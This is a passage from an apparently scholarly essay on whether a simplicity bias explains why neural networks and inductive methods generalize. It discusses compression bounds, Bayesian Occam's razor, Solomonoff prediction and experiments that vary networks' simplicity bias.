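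They then calculated a guarantee for each network from its compressed size. This guarantee extends the earlier one for rules with short codewords to rules that make some training errors. For instance, if a network trained on 100,000 examples compresses to 5,000 bits, its error on new data is very probably at most 13 percentage points above its training error. On the tables, the guaranteed limit came close to their measured test error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for low complexity almost entirely explains the networks' success.

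That conclusion is too strong. The guarantee would hold for any code fixed in advance, and it is useful here only because networks with short codes happened to fit the tables. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this objection to the earlier paper by Lotfi and colleagues that introduced the compression method, arguing that linking short codes to good prediction takes an assumption about the data as well as the bound. The method also forces networks to have short codes by restricting what training can adjust, so its results are weak evidence of how strongly ordinary training tends to produce short rules. Without a comparable learner that lacks this tendency, nobody can tell how much it contributed to good prediction.

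The experiment does establish that these tables have short rules that fit well, even in a code designed for pictures. It doesn't settle whether short rules are the best ones for tables. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) argues that the bias is not useful for every task. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the paper finds that the standard networks are nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

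### Language models before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether language models assign higher probability to simpler number sequences. They generated the sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to more complex sequences, and the bias toward simple ones was stronger in the largest version than in much smaller versions.

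GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of human writing, in which simple sequences are presumably common, so they repeated the test with untrained networks. They gave the older model GPT-2 random weights and used it to generate sequences of two symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. In a million sequences of length 10, the simpler ones came up exponentially more often. The untrained networks also predicted the next symbol better than chance when the true sequence was simple, though Wolpert's theorem requires their average accuracy over all sequences to be one half.

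For sequences of length 100, Goldblum and colleagues compared 100,000 samples from each network with coin tosses, which had an average complexity of 98.36.

| Size of GPT-2 | Average complexity, untrained | Average complexity, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

With so many samples, the difference between the untrained networks and the coin is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is less than half a percent. It is this small partly because the measure is crude. For example, ninety-nine zeros followed by a single 1 count as maximally complex, because no shorter block produces them by repetition. The untrained networks could therefore be more biased toward simplicity than these figures suggest. Even so, the effect of training on text was about a hundred times larger than this difference. The table is good evidence that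 human text is full of repetition, but much weaker evidence that untrained networks are strongly biased toward simplicity.

### One learner for many fields

Goldblum and colleagues conclude from these results that a single flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can work in many fields, and that the no-free-lunch theorems should not influence how to build one. They point out that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have replaced specialized methods for images, speech and text.

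Goldblum and colleagues also argue that one learner can suit both small and large datasets. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does well on the CIFAR datasets but falls behind on the much larger ImageNet. ViT-B/16, a large transformer, does the reverse. The researchers trained both networks, averaged their outputs with an adjustable weight, and penalized weight on the larger network. They did the same with Swin-B, another large transformer.

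| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin-B | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet with ViT-B/16 | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet with Swin-B | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The combinations nearly matched the better network everywhere, except that adding ViT-B/16 lowered the score on CIFAR-100 by three points. But all three collections contain photographs, so the experiment varies the amount of data but not the field. "Simple" here also means "prefers the smaller of two networks", which is very different from "has a short program".

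Another of their arguments depends only on the number of hypotheses, not on how simple they are. They calculate that if somebody chose the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, the chosen model's error on those examples would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on new data.

The most persuasive evidence for this reply is that transformers succeed in so many fields. This is hard to explain unless data from those fields share some feature that transformers can exploit. It's less clear that the shared feature is having a short description.

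### Short programs that are out of reach

A low Kolmogorov complexity is not enough to make data learnable in practice. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits. The string therefore has a short description, which an ideal learner with unlimited time would find. But cryptographers believe that for good generators, no feasible method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

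Even a simple, visible rule can produce data that are complicated for a learner with limited computation. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict a cellular automaton many steps ahead. The automaton is a row of cells that all change together according to one small rule. With enough computation, a model could apply the rule step by step, which takes only a short program. Models with less computation instead learned an increasingly long list of regularities, such as patterns that move along the row and what happens when they collide. The shortest description of the data therefore did not help these models.

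Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a standard transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well. The data must therefore be simple in the language the learner uses, which low Kolmogorov complexity does not guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

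Abrahão and Arroyo (2023), in *Nomic realism, simplicity, and the simplicity bubble effect*, describe a further risk. According to results they cite, even in a world so orderly that a formal theory generates all possible data, a learning algorithm given enough data may be misled by its bias towards simplicity. It may settle on a theory that fits everything so far but is not the best one overall. This is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because the ideal learner in that theorem is not an algorithm and receives inputs drawn at random from the whole set it must label.

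### How much structure natural data contain

Finzi, Wilson and colleagues also measured how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from natural data. They set a computing budget and, among the models that can be trained and run within it, look for the one that gives the shortest total description of a dataset. That total is the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with its help. The information in the chosen model is the dataset's "epiplexity", and the remaining information in the dataset looks random to the learner.

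In a comparison of web text, records of chess games and small images, using models of up to 160 million weights, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information in all three. Text had the most structure and images the least. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Estimates for far larger datasets, based on published learning curves, also put language first and images last.

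Randomness in pixels need not make it hard to recognize a cat, so these figures do not show that image labels are complex. But they do count against the idea that natural data follow a short rule that a practical learner could find. If there were such a rule, the extractable structure would stop growing once the learner had found it, but in the estimates it keeps growing with the dataset. When the reducible part of a learning curve falls in proportion to D^-b, where D is the amount of data, the structure grows in proportion to D^(1−b). With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. Finzi and colleagues allow that a much simpler program might exist, such as a simulation of the laws of physics, but running it would take far too much computation. They conclude that, for practical purposes, natural data must count as highly complex in structure.

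These measurements support a weaker claim than that real data have short descriptions. Natural data contain a lot of structure, but the amount grows more slowly than the data. This is close to what Lattimore and Hutter's second theorem requires, because its bound is small whenever the target's complexity is small compared with the number of training examples. A learner with a simplicity bias can therefore succeed on data with very long rules if it gets enough examples.

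### Learning from programs before seeing real data

If natural data resemble the output of short programs, training on such output should help a model predict natural data. This is a fairer test than compressing benchmarks with networks that have trained on them, because the programs are chosen before the model sees any natural data. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, fed random strings through networks with random weights and trained a transformer to predict the results. The transformer then did better than chance at predicting six datasets it had never seen, and it improved with scale. But it only sometimes beat a simple model that uses at most the last five characters. Bloem argues that the no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies once we assume that a computational process produced the data. That assumption is much weaker than assuming the data are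 simple, because the program for the process may be very long.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went further and trained one network to write programs in a minimal programming language and another to predict their output. The first network earned rewards for programs that taught the second something in line with its recent progress, and a penalty kept it close to a prior that favours short programs. Without any training on natural data, the second network became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as computing power increased. Cowsik and colleagues used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but this could account for only a little of the improvement across so many kinds of data.

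This is the best recent evidence that data from different fields share regularities with the output of programs. But two of the results fit poorly with a general preference for short programs. DNA was an exception to the pattern of improvement, and progress was much slower when Cowsik and colleagues drew programs from a fixed prior like Solomonoff's, without the rewards. The slower progress suggests that shortness alone is a poor guide to which programs produce output resembling natural data. It does not prove that natural data are complex, because many short programs may print something trivial and waste training time.

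More specific assumptions can work well on the kind of data they suit. In the same study, training on artificial grammars helped a great deal with language-like data but less reliably with other kinds. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model that trained only on artificial sequences and had to work out natural language from the passage it was given. The sequences shared no words or grammar with real text, but the researchers had designed them to have similar statistics. Such a model succeeds because somebody matched its prior to the data, and critics of the second razor have always accepted that a well-matched prior helps.

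## Defences of simplicity that do not assume a simple world

A defence of simplicity that relies on a well-matched prior requires evidence about the data. Some defenders have looked for a justification that would hold even if the world were complicated. The best-known attempt uses only ordinary probability theory.

### The automatic razor

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, argues that Bayesian reasoning favours simpler models even if simple and complex models have equal prior probability. A model here is a family of hypotheses with a prior probability for each. To compare two models, a Bayesian calculates how probable each one made the observed data. A flexible model can fit many datasets, but its probabilities must add up to one, so it assigns less to each than a rigid model assigns to the few it fits.

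Suppose somebody tosses a coin ten times and gets five heads, in some particular order. According to one model the coin is fair, so every sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/2^10, or 1/1,024. According to the other model, the coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, and all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. The probability of the sequence is then the average of p^5 × (1 − p)^5 over all these values:

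- ∫₀¹ p^5 (1 − p)^5 dp = (5! × 5!)/11! = 1/2,772

The data favour the fair coin by 2,772 to 1,024, or about 2.7 to 1. The flexible model includes the fair coin as a special case, so its best hypothesis fits just as well. But the model as a whole gives the data a lower probability, because it also spreads probability over lopsided sequences. For instance, it gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11. If nine of the ten tosses had been heads, the flexible model would have given the sequence a probability of 1/110, and the data would have favoured it by about 9 to 1.

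The effect can be much larger with more parameters. MacKay asks how the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 continues. Most people add 4 each time and answer 15, 19. But the rule "replace x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11" produces the same four numbers and continues with −19.9. MacKay compares two models, one that adds some whole number each time and one that applies some cubic rule of this form, with fractions as coefficients. If the first number and the added number can each be any whole number from −50 to 50, the data have a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under the adding model. Under the cubic model, which has three fractions to set, the probability is about 2.5 in a trillion. With equal priors on the two models, the odds in favour of adding are about forty million to one.

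### Where the prior does the work

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, objects that arguments of this kind still rely on a prior bias towards simplicity. Suppose a simple theory S can be true in one way and a complex theory C in k ways. If S and C get equal priors, and C's is split equally among its k versions, S starts with a probability of 1/2 and each version of C with 1/(2k). If the data then rule out everything except S and one version of C, S is k times as probable as that version, just as it was before any data came in. Someone who began with equal priors for S and every version of C would find the two survivors equally probable. A Bayesian therefore has to choose a bias, because equal priors for the theories mean unequal priors for the ways they can be true, and vice versa.

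Suppose the flexible model of the coin allows only the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 for the probability of heads. If the two models have equal priors, 0.50 starts with about a hundred times the probability of 0.51. Five heads in ten tosses favour 0.50 over 0.51 by a factor of only 1.002, so nearly all of the preference for an exactly fair coin over a nearly fair one comes from the prior. If all 101 values start out equally probable instead, 0.50 and 0.51 each end up with a probability of about 2.7 percent.

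The size of the automatic penalty also depends on the prior within the flexible model. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two laws for a falling object. One makes the distance fallen a quadratic function of time, and the other adds a cubic term with an unknown coefficient. Fowlie calculates that four measurements favour the quadratic law by about 120 to 1 if the prior for the coefficient has a width of 50 metres per second cubed. If the width is far below 1, the data favour neither law. The right width depends on what the cubic term represents. It could be large for a sheet of paper that flutters as it falls, but it should be tiny for a possible drift in the strength of gravity. Fowlie adds that someone with strong reasons to believe in such a drift should favour the cubic law from the start and expect it to predict better.

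MacKay admits that there is "no such thing as inference or prediction without assumptions", but holds that the details of the prior affect only the size of the penalty, not whether it exists. With Fowlie's narrow prior, the penalty shrinks to almost nothing.

The penalty also applies to a model's flexibility, not to how complicated its content is. Suppose somebody had written down the cubic rule with the coefficients −1/11, 9/11 and 23/11 before seeing MacKay's sequence. The only unknown would then be the first number, so this model would give the data a probability of 1/101. In the adding model, the added number is also unknown, so the probability is 1/101². The data would favour the complicated rule by 101 to 1. Hardly anybody would have written down that rule in advance, but this is a fact about people's prior beliefs.

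The automatic razor therefore follows correctly from certain priors, and these are often reasonable. Mints try to make balanced coins, for example, so it makes sense to give extra prior probability to a coin being fair. Someone without that kind of background knowledge has no reason to put half of the total prior probability on the coin being exactly fair.

### Simplicity as a strategy

Minimum description length is a method that chooses the model giving the shortest total description of the data. Grünwald defends it without claiming that simple models are more likely to be true. Webb had asked what use simple models are in a complex world. Grünwald replies that "choose simple models at small sample sizes" is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

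Grünwald's example is a set of noisy measurements of the function e^x for x between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals e^x, so in this setting the truth is infinitely complex. With few measurements and no limit on the degree, the best-fitting polynomial will follow the noise and may make very bad predictions, but the best-fitting quadratic will probably do about as well on new data as on the old. As measurements accumulate, the method chooses polynomials of higher and higher degree that get closer and closer to e^x.

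Grünwald also denies that the choice of code is arbitrary. The refined form of the method measures how well a model as a whole can fit random data, and this measure does not depend on how anyone writes down the individual hypotheses. For example, two laws from psychology relate the intensity of a stimulus, x, to its perceived strength. Stevens's law is ax^b and Fechner's is a × ln(x + b), so both have two adjustable parameters. Myung and colleagues generated noisy samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to them. Stevens's law, the wrong one, fitted better in 67 percent of the trials. The refined method assigns Stevens's law a higher complexity, so it selects Fechner's when both fit equally well.

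This is a good reply to the charge that the strategy depends on a naive belief about the world. But the refined method measures the flexibility of a set of hypotheses, so it supports simple hypothesis classes, as Sterkenburg's argument does, and not short individual rules. The strategy also guarantees less than the example suggests. A quadratic predicts well there because some quadratic stays within 0.05 of e^x over the whole interval. If the true function were a rapid wave such as sin(50x), the best quadratic would do hardly better than a constant. The learner would know this from the quadratic's error on the measurements, but would still predict badly.

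Despite the objection to the Bayesian argument, Kelly also defends the razor as an efficient strategy for finding true theories. By preferring simple theories, an inquirer can limit how often they change their mind before reaching the true one. Kelly finds that this justifies the razor for choosing among models with different numbers of parameters, but not for inferring arbitrary computable functions. The argument leaves open whether the second razor is true.

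### A mixture that loses little to any program

The universal prior has a stronger guarantee, which holds for every possible sequence of data. Suppose a predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next bit. Its loss at each step is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. The total loss is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gives to the whole sequence x.

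Now combine many predictors into one. If predictor i gives the sequence x the probability P_i(x), and the weights w_i are positive and add up to at most one, the mixture gives x the probability M(x) = w_1 P_1(x) + w_2 P_2(x) + … The guarantee follows in two lines:

- M(x) ≥ w_i × P_i(x), because no other term in the sum is negative
- −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P_i(x) + log₂(1/w_i), by taking logarithms and changing signs

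The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any member i by at most log₂(1/w_i) bits, even if an adversary chooses the data. The universal prior includes every program, with weight 2^(−length), where length is measured in bits. Its total loss exceeds that of any 100-bit program by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. If that program predicts every bit correctly with certainty, the mixture can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times.

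The guarantee does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because it is relative to the other predictors. If a fair coin produces the sequence, no program can be expected to predict it well, and neither can the mixture. Sterkenburg compares this kind of argument to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but tried to show that it will succeed if any method can.

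### Whether simplicity earns the guarantee

The two-line proof uses the weights of the programs but not their lengths. Swapping the weights of a short program and a long one gives an equally valid guarantee, as with the codewords in the counting bounds. Because infinitely many programs share a total weight of one, the weights must shrink towards zero as programs get longer. This forces a preference for short programs only in the limit, since one can still rank any finite set of programs by weight in any order.

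*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) examines the argument that enthusiasts draw from such results. The argument starts from the premises that predictors based on the universal prior prefer simple sequences and that these predictors are reliable in essentially every case, meaning every case in which the source of the data is effective. Roughly, a source is effective if a computer could approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. The argument concludes that a preference for simplicity leads to reliable prediction.

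Sterkenburg then uses a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter to restate the first premise. One can define the universal predictors either by feeding random bits to a universal computer and recording how often each output appears, or as mixtures of all effective sources, with any effective set of positive weights. By the theorem, both definitions give exactly the same class of predictors. The apparent preference for simplicity is therefore an assumption that the source is effective. The argument then shows only that predictors based on this assumption are reliable when it is true. Every Bayesian mixture has a similar property with respect to its own assumptions.

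In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that the random bits need not come from a fair coin. For example, if a coin lands 1 three-quarters of the time, a program of ten ones has a probability of about 0.056, and a program of four zeros about 0.004. The longer program now gets more weight, but the class of universal predictors stays the same. These predictors are reliable because they never give a sequence less than some fixed fraction of the probability that any member of the class gives it. Sterkenburg does not see Occam's razor adding anything to this explanation.

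The objection succeeds because the guarantee comes from including every program. A preference for short programs mainly determines which competing predictors the mixture matches soonest.

### Simple in which language

The length of a program also depends on the language, so it is doubtful that "simple" means more than "preferred by this learner". Ebtekar and colleagues point out that every prior corresponds to a code, so any prior can be read as a simplicity bias, even that of a learner who expects a run of zeros to change into ones after the tenth. Insisting on a universal programming language helps only in the long run. For any two such languages, the difference in a sequence's complexity per bit shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. But Sterkenburg notes that for any given sequence, one can find languages that disagree about its complexity by any amount. Kelly adds that someone has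 to encode the data before a learner receives them. If an instrument records green emeralds as 0 and blue ones as 1, emeralds that stay green give a constant sequence. If it records whether an emerald is "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for green up to a certain date and blue afterwards, emeralds that change colour on that date give the constant sequence.

### Neth's dilemma

The standard reply to the worry that the universal prior depends on the choice of language is that two universal priors based on different languages will almost certainly converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. Defenders answer the objection that no algorithm can compute the universal prior by saying that a computer can approximate it, for instance by searching for short programs and stopping after a fixed time. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that nobody can rely on both replies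 at once.

The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by repeatedly computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choosing the less likely bit. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Every computable predictor therefore fails to predict some computable sequence, and different predictors can fail on different sequences.

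For example, a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss always gives 0 a probability of 1/2. If ties go to 0, Putnam's construction produces an endless run of zeros for this predictor. Another computable predictor might always give 0 a probability of 1, and no number of zeros will bring the two predictions closer. Nobody would offer either predictor as a serious approximation to the universal prior, but Neth shows that nothing rules out the same permanent disagreement between approximations that people might use. A theorem of Nielsen and Stewart implies that such predictors may even give a positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement.

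If we accept only approximations that agree on which sequences are impossible, they will all rule out some computable pattern in advance, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. So the different languages converge only if we keep the version of the prior that nobody can compute, and anyone who wants a usable method has to defend a particular language.

Sterkenburg goes further and argues that "approximate the universal prior" is hardly advice. For any computable method, one can choose a universal computer and a set of time limits that make the method count as an approximation. The only recommendation left is to include as many hypotheses as possible in the prior, and Sterkenburg questions whether reaching it required so much mathematics.

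### Accessible instead of simple

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute measure of simplicity. They propose that a learner should prefer whatever is accessible from its "information vantage point", meaning the information it already has.

In the toy example with the numbers 0 to 18, the function x and the wrap-around cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit the three examples 4, 8 and 11. Capacity alone gives no reason to prefer x. The function x belongs to the class of straight lines, which contains 19² = 361 functions. The cubic multiplies out to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, so it belongs to the class of functions formed by adding any straight line to x³ − 4x², which also contains 361 functions. Each class contains exactly one function that fits all three examples, and the standard guarantee on the generalization gap is the same for both.

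The class of cubics and simpler polynomials is much larger, with 130,321 functions. Nineteen of them fit the three examples, and each makes a different prediction for the input 0.

The second small class looks like cheating because somebody chose its leading terms after seeing the data. Ebtekar and colleagues ask why the straight lines don't look equally contrived. Their low degree isn't a sufficient explanation, because the function that sends the numbers below 10 to 0 and the rest to 10 is easy to program, yet low-degree polynomials fit it terribly. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that people can easily write a program that picks x after seeing only the first example, but have no comparable way to pick the cubic before seeing all three examples unless they build equivalent information into the program.

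A piece of information is more accessible the shorter the instruction needed to retrieve it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can download it, and someone who has memorized the play needs only its title to recall it. A method can be accessible because it is simple, such as "always predict 1", or because it is already in a software library. A method that contains next year's sports results would predict them well, but it is inaccessible.

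To make this precise, Ebtekar and colleagues give a universal computer access to a store of background information q, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. They then feed it random programs. M^q(x) is the probability that its output begins with the data x. For any rival predictor with code p, their theorem implies:

- loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)) + c

M^(p,q)(x) is the probability that the universal predictor would assign to x if it were given the rival's code as well as q. The logarithm is therefore the number of bits that having the code would save, which measures the information the code adds to q about the data. The constant c depends only on the choice of universal computer. A rival can therefore do much better than the universal predictor only if its code already contains information about the data that the universal predictor lacks.

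The proof again uses the fact that a mixture predicts almost as well as any of its members. A universal predictor with access to the rival's code could run it with a short fixed program, so its loss would exceed the rival's by at most a constant number of bits. Removing access to the code adds exactly the number of bits given by the logarithm.

Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses, and the rival's code happens to contain the results. The rival loses nothing and the universal predictor loses about 1,000 bits. The new guarantee allows this gap because the code contains about 1,000 bits of information about the tosses. Now suppose the rival's code instead contains a million unrelated random bits. The earlier guarantee, based on length, would allow the universal predictor to fall a million bits behind, but the new one allows hardly any gap, because those bits contain no information about the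 data.

### An answer to a different question

Ebtekar and colleagues concede that no program can compute their ideal or even approximate it well. Any predictor that a computer can run may do infinitely worse than a rival that takes about as long to run and confidently predicts the opposite. The theorem therefore does not apply to any usable learner. It also assumes unlimited computing time, which stretches the meaning of "accessible". They leave versions with a time limit to future work.

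The proposal improves on absolute simplicity by making the choice of language less arbitrary, since what information a learner has is a matter of fact. But the preference now openly depends on the learner's situation, and someone who started with different information would prefer different rules, which is much the same as what critics had said about simplicity.

The constant also matters when data are scarce. Each label in the toy example carries log₂ 19 bits, so the three observed labels carry fewer than 13 bits in total. If c were 20 bits, the theorem would not help us decide whether to expect 0 or 9 for the input 0. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose a universal computer that makes the constants small, but this is again a choice of language.

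The accessibility defence mostly addresses a different question, because the theorem does not imply the second razor. If the cubic were the true function, a learner that expected x would be wrong about the input 0. The theorem would still hold, because only a rival that already had information about the cubic could have done much better. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their predictor will be accurate. They offer a reason not to regret using it, which would be useful to someone who must predict without knowing the source.

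They also think that the largest AI systems roughly approximate universal induction. Their evidence includes a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that random weights in a wide network are disproportionately likely to produce functions that a much narrower network could compute. They leave open whether this bias extends to short programs in general and what it means for networks trained in the usual way.

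## Experiments that vary the network's preference or the complexity of the target

To test directly whether simplicity causes good prediction, researchers have to change either how strongly a network prefers simple functions or how complex the target is, and then measure the error on new data. They have run several such tests in recent years, mostly on small networks.

### Measuring the preference

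Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis introduced a way to measure the preference in 2018. They gave a network random weights, recorded how it labelled every possible input, and repeated this many times with fresh weights. With seven yes-or-no features there are 128 inputs and 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all of these were equally probable, a hundred million random networks would almost certainly compute a hundred million different functions. Instead, simple functions come up over and over. The frequencies roughly obey a limit:

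- probability of function f ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the function's 128 labels, and a and b are constants. Each extra bit of complexity lowers a function's maximum possible probability by the same factor. This is only an upper limit, so some simple functions can be rare too.

Training might override this preference. To test this, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data from different random starting weights. They stopped each network once it fitted all the training labels, and counted how often each labelling of the test inputs came up. They also estimated how often each labelling would come up among networks with random weights that happened to fit the training data. Finding such networks by random sampling would take far too long, so they used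 an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two sets of frequencies agreed closely for several network designs, on images, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere. The training method and its settings made smaller differences. In these two-class problems, at least, a trained network's preference seems to come mostly from its design.

### Small weights and short programs

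Standard training methods also tend to keep weights small, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that small weights and short programs are closely related in one type of network. Every weight in this network is a whole number of fixed steps. In the simplest version, the cost of a network is the total size of its weights, counted in steps. For a function f whose shortest program has K(f) bits, the theorem is:

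- lowest cost of a network that computes f ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as K(f) grows. If the shortest program has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

One half of the proof turns networks into programs. A list of a network's non-zero weights describes the network, and if there are N of them, giving the position of each takes about log₂ N bits. A network with a low cost has few non-zero weights, so it has a short description. The other half turns programs into networks. It stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and adds a small circuit to read and run it.

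The theorem assumes a looped network, which applies the same layers repeatedly and has a memory that grows as it runs, so it can run any program. Most networks are not like this. The theorem also describes the network with the lowest possible cost, which training may never find. And the formula may be accurate only for enormous programs. To store a string of a million bits, the construction in the proof uses about 375,000 non-zero weights, more than seven times the number the formula gives.

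The same paper also considers random weights in ever larger looped networks. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost all networks never produce any output. If it grows without limit, networks with small weights almost never occur. So random weights do not reproduce Solomonoff's universal prior in any obvious way, though the paper leaves the second case open. None of this settles whether a preference for short programs improves prediction, because the theorem makes no assumption about the data.

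### Weakening the preference

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025) varied the network's preference for simple functions by changing the size of its starting weights. Each unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the sum, in this case tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. When the weights are small, most sums fall on the nearly straight middle part of the curve, so similar inputs give similar outputs. Large weights push the sums towards the flat ends, where a unit behaves almost like a switch. Small differences between inputs then grow from layer to layer, and networks with random weights compute complex functions more often.

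The networks had ten layers of 40 units. Mingard and colleagues drew the starting weights from a normal distribution and varied its standard deviation from 1, which gives a strong simplicity bias, to 8, which gives a weaker one. For each target, they trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted every label, then tested them on the other 64.

On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias toward simplicity had much higher test error. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds of network did poorly. The strongly biased networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the others typically learned more complex ones. Since every network had zero training error, differences in how well they fit the training data cannot explain the result.

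Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−cK), all functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to 2^((1−c)K). If c is 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is as likely to compute a function of 20 bits as one of 100 bits. If c is 0.9, each 20-bit function is still 2^72 times as probable as each 100-bit function, but the 100-bit functions are together 256 times as probable as the 20-bit ones. In their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues stressed that even a modest reduction in the bias can make performance much worse.

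Large starting weights could also do harm for a reason unrelated to simplicity, by making training more difficult. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome without training any networks. They measured how often untrained networks compute functions of each complexity, and multiplied this by the chance that the best functions of that complexity would fit all the training data. The products matched the main features of what the trained networks learned, for both strengths of bias and several sizes of training set. This is good evidence that the preference, rather than difficulty in training, caused most of the difference.

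They also discarded every function above a set complexity cap. When the cap was below the target's complexity, learners usually could not fit the training data. Error was lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As they raised the cap further, error grew steadily for a learner that picks at random among the fitting functions, but it hardly changed for the strongly biased network. The network's own bias already steered it away from the complex functions that a lower cap would have discarded.

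### Is it simplicity or just concentration?

A strong simplicity bias concentrates most of the probability on relatively few functions. One might infer from the counting theorems that this concentration itself helps models generalize, regardless of which functions the bias favours.

A thought experiment shows that it matters which functions a learner's prior favors, even when the prior's concentration stays the same. Suppose we toss a coin once for each of the 128 inputs, and from then on reverse the network's label for every input where the coin landed heads. The altered learner's prior is exactly as concentrated as before, but on functions that look random. To fit a simple target, the network inside must now fit that target with about half of its labels reversed at random, which is a very complex target. Mingard and colleagues found that their networks did poorly on such targets. The altered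 learner would do well only on targets that become simple when the same labels are reversed.

Low error on new data requires a bias concentrated on functions close to the target, and a simplicity bias does this when the target is simple. The incidental reading, that simplicity merely accompanies the real cause, is therefore wrong about error on new data, but right about the guarantee on the generalization gap.

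### Images, and the limits of the intervention

Mingard and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights and more layers each weakened the simplicity bias and raised the error on new images. They then made the MNIST target more complex by corrupting 25 or 50 percent of the training labels, and the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank. This is a weaker test than the one with yes-or-no features, because corrupted labels are noise with no rule to learn.

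The researchers could not make the simplicity bias much stronger than it is in ordinary networks. They also could not weaken it in networks with the more common ReLU activation function, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The experiments therefore show what happens when a network has less simplicity bias than usual, but not whether more would help.

These experiments also do not show the bias doing clear harm. By the no-free-lunch theorem, losses on other targets must offset the advantage on simple ones, but there are so many complex targets that the loss on each can be tiny. If a bias gains 40 percentage points on one target in a million, it needs to lose an average of only about 0.00004 points on each of the others. To see clear harm, an experiment has to use targets with a pattern that the network's bias does not favour.

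### Targets with a pattern that standard networks miss

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found such targets in modular arithmetic. Each input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by M. As the sum increases, the label switches back and forth, more often when M is smaller. They used M = 10, 7 and 4.

A ReLU network learned only the version with M = 10. It could fit the training data perfectly for the other two, but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues adjusted a constant that multiplies the input to each activation function. A larger constant shifts the network's preference towards functions that vary more rapidly. For networks with a bell-shaped activation function, the best constant was larger for the versions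 whose labels switched more often.

This is the clearest case of a standard simplicity bias doing harm. Teney and colleagues chose the constant because it changes the network's preference without changing the size of the weights, which could affect training in other ways. But the constant also changes the size of the training steps, so it does not remove that confound entirely. Some activation functions failed whatever the constant was, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough.

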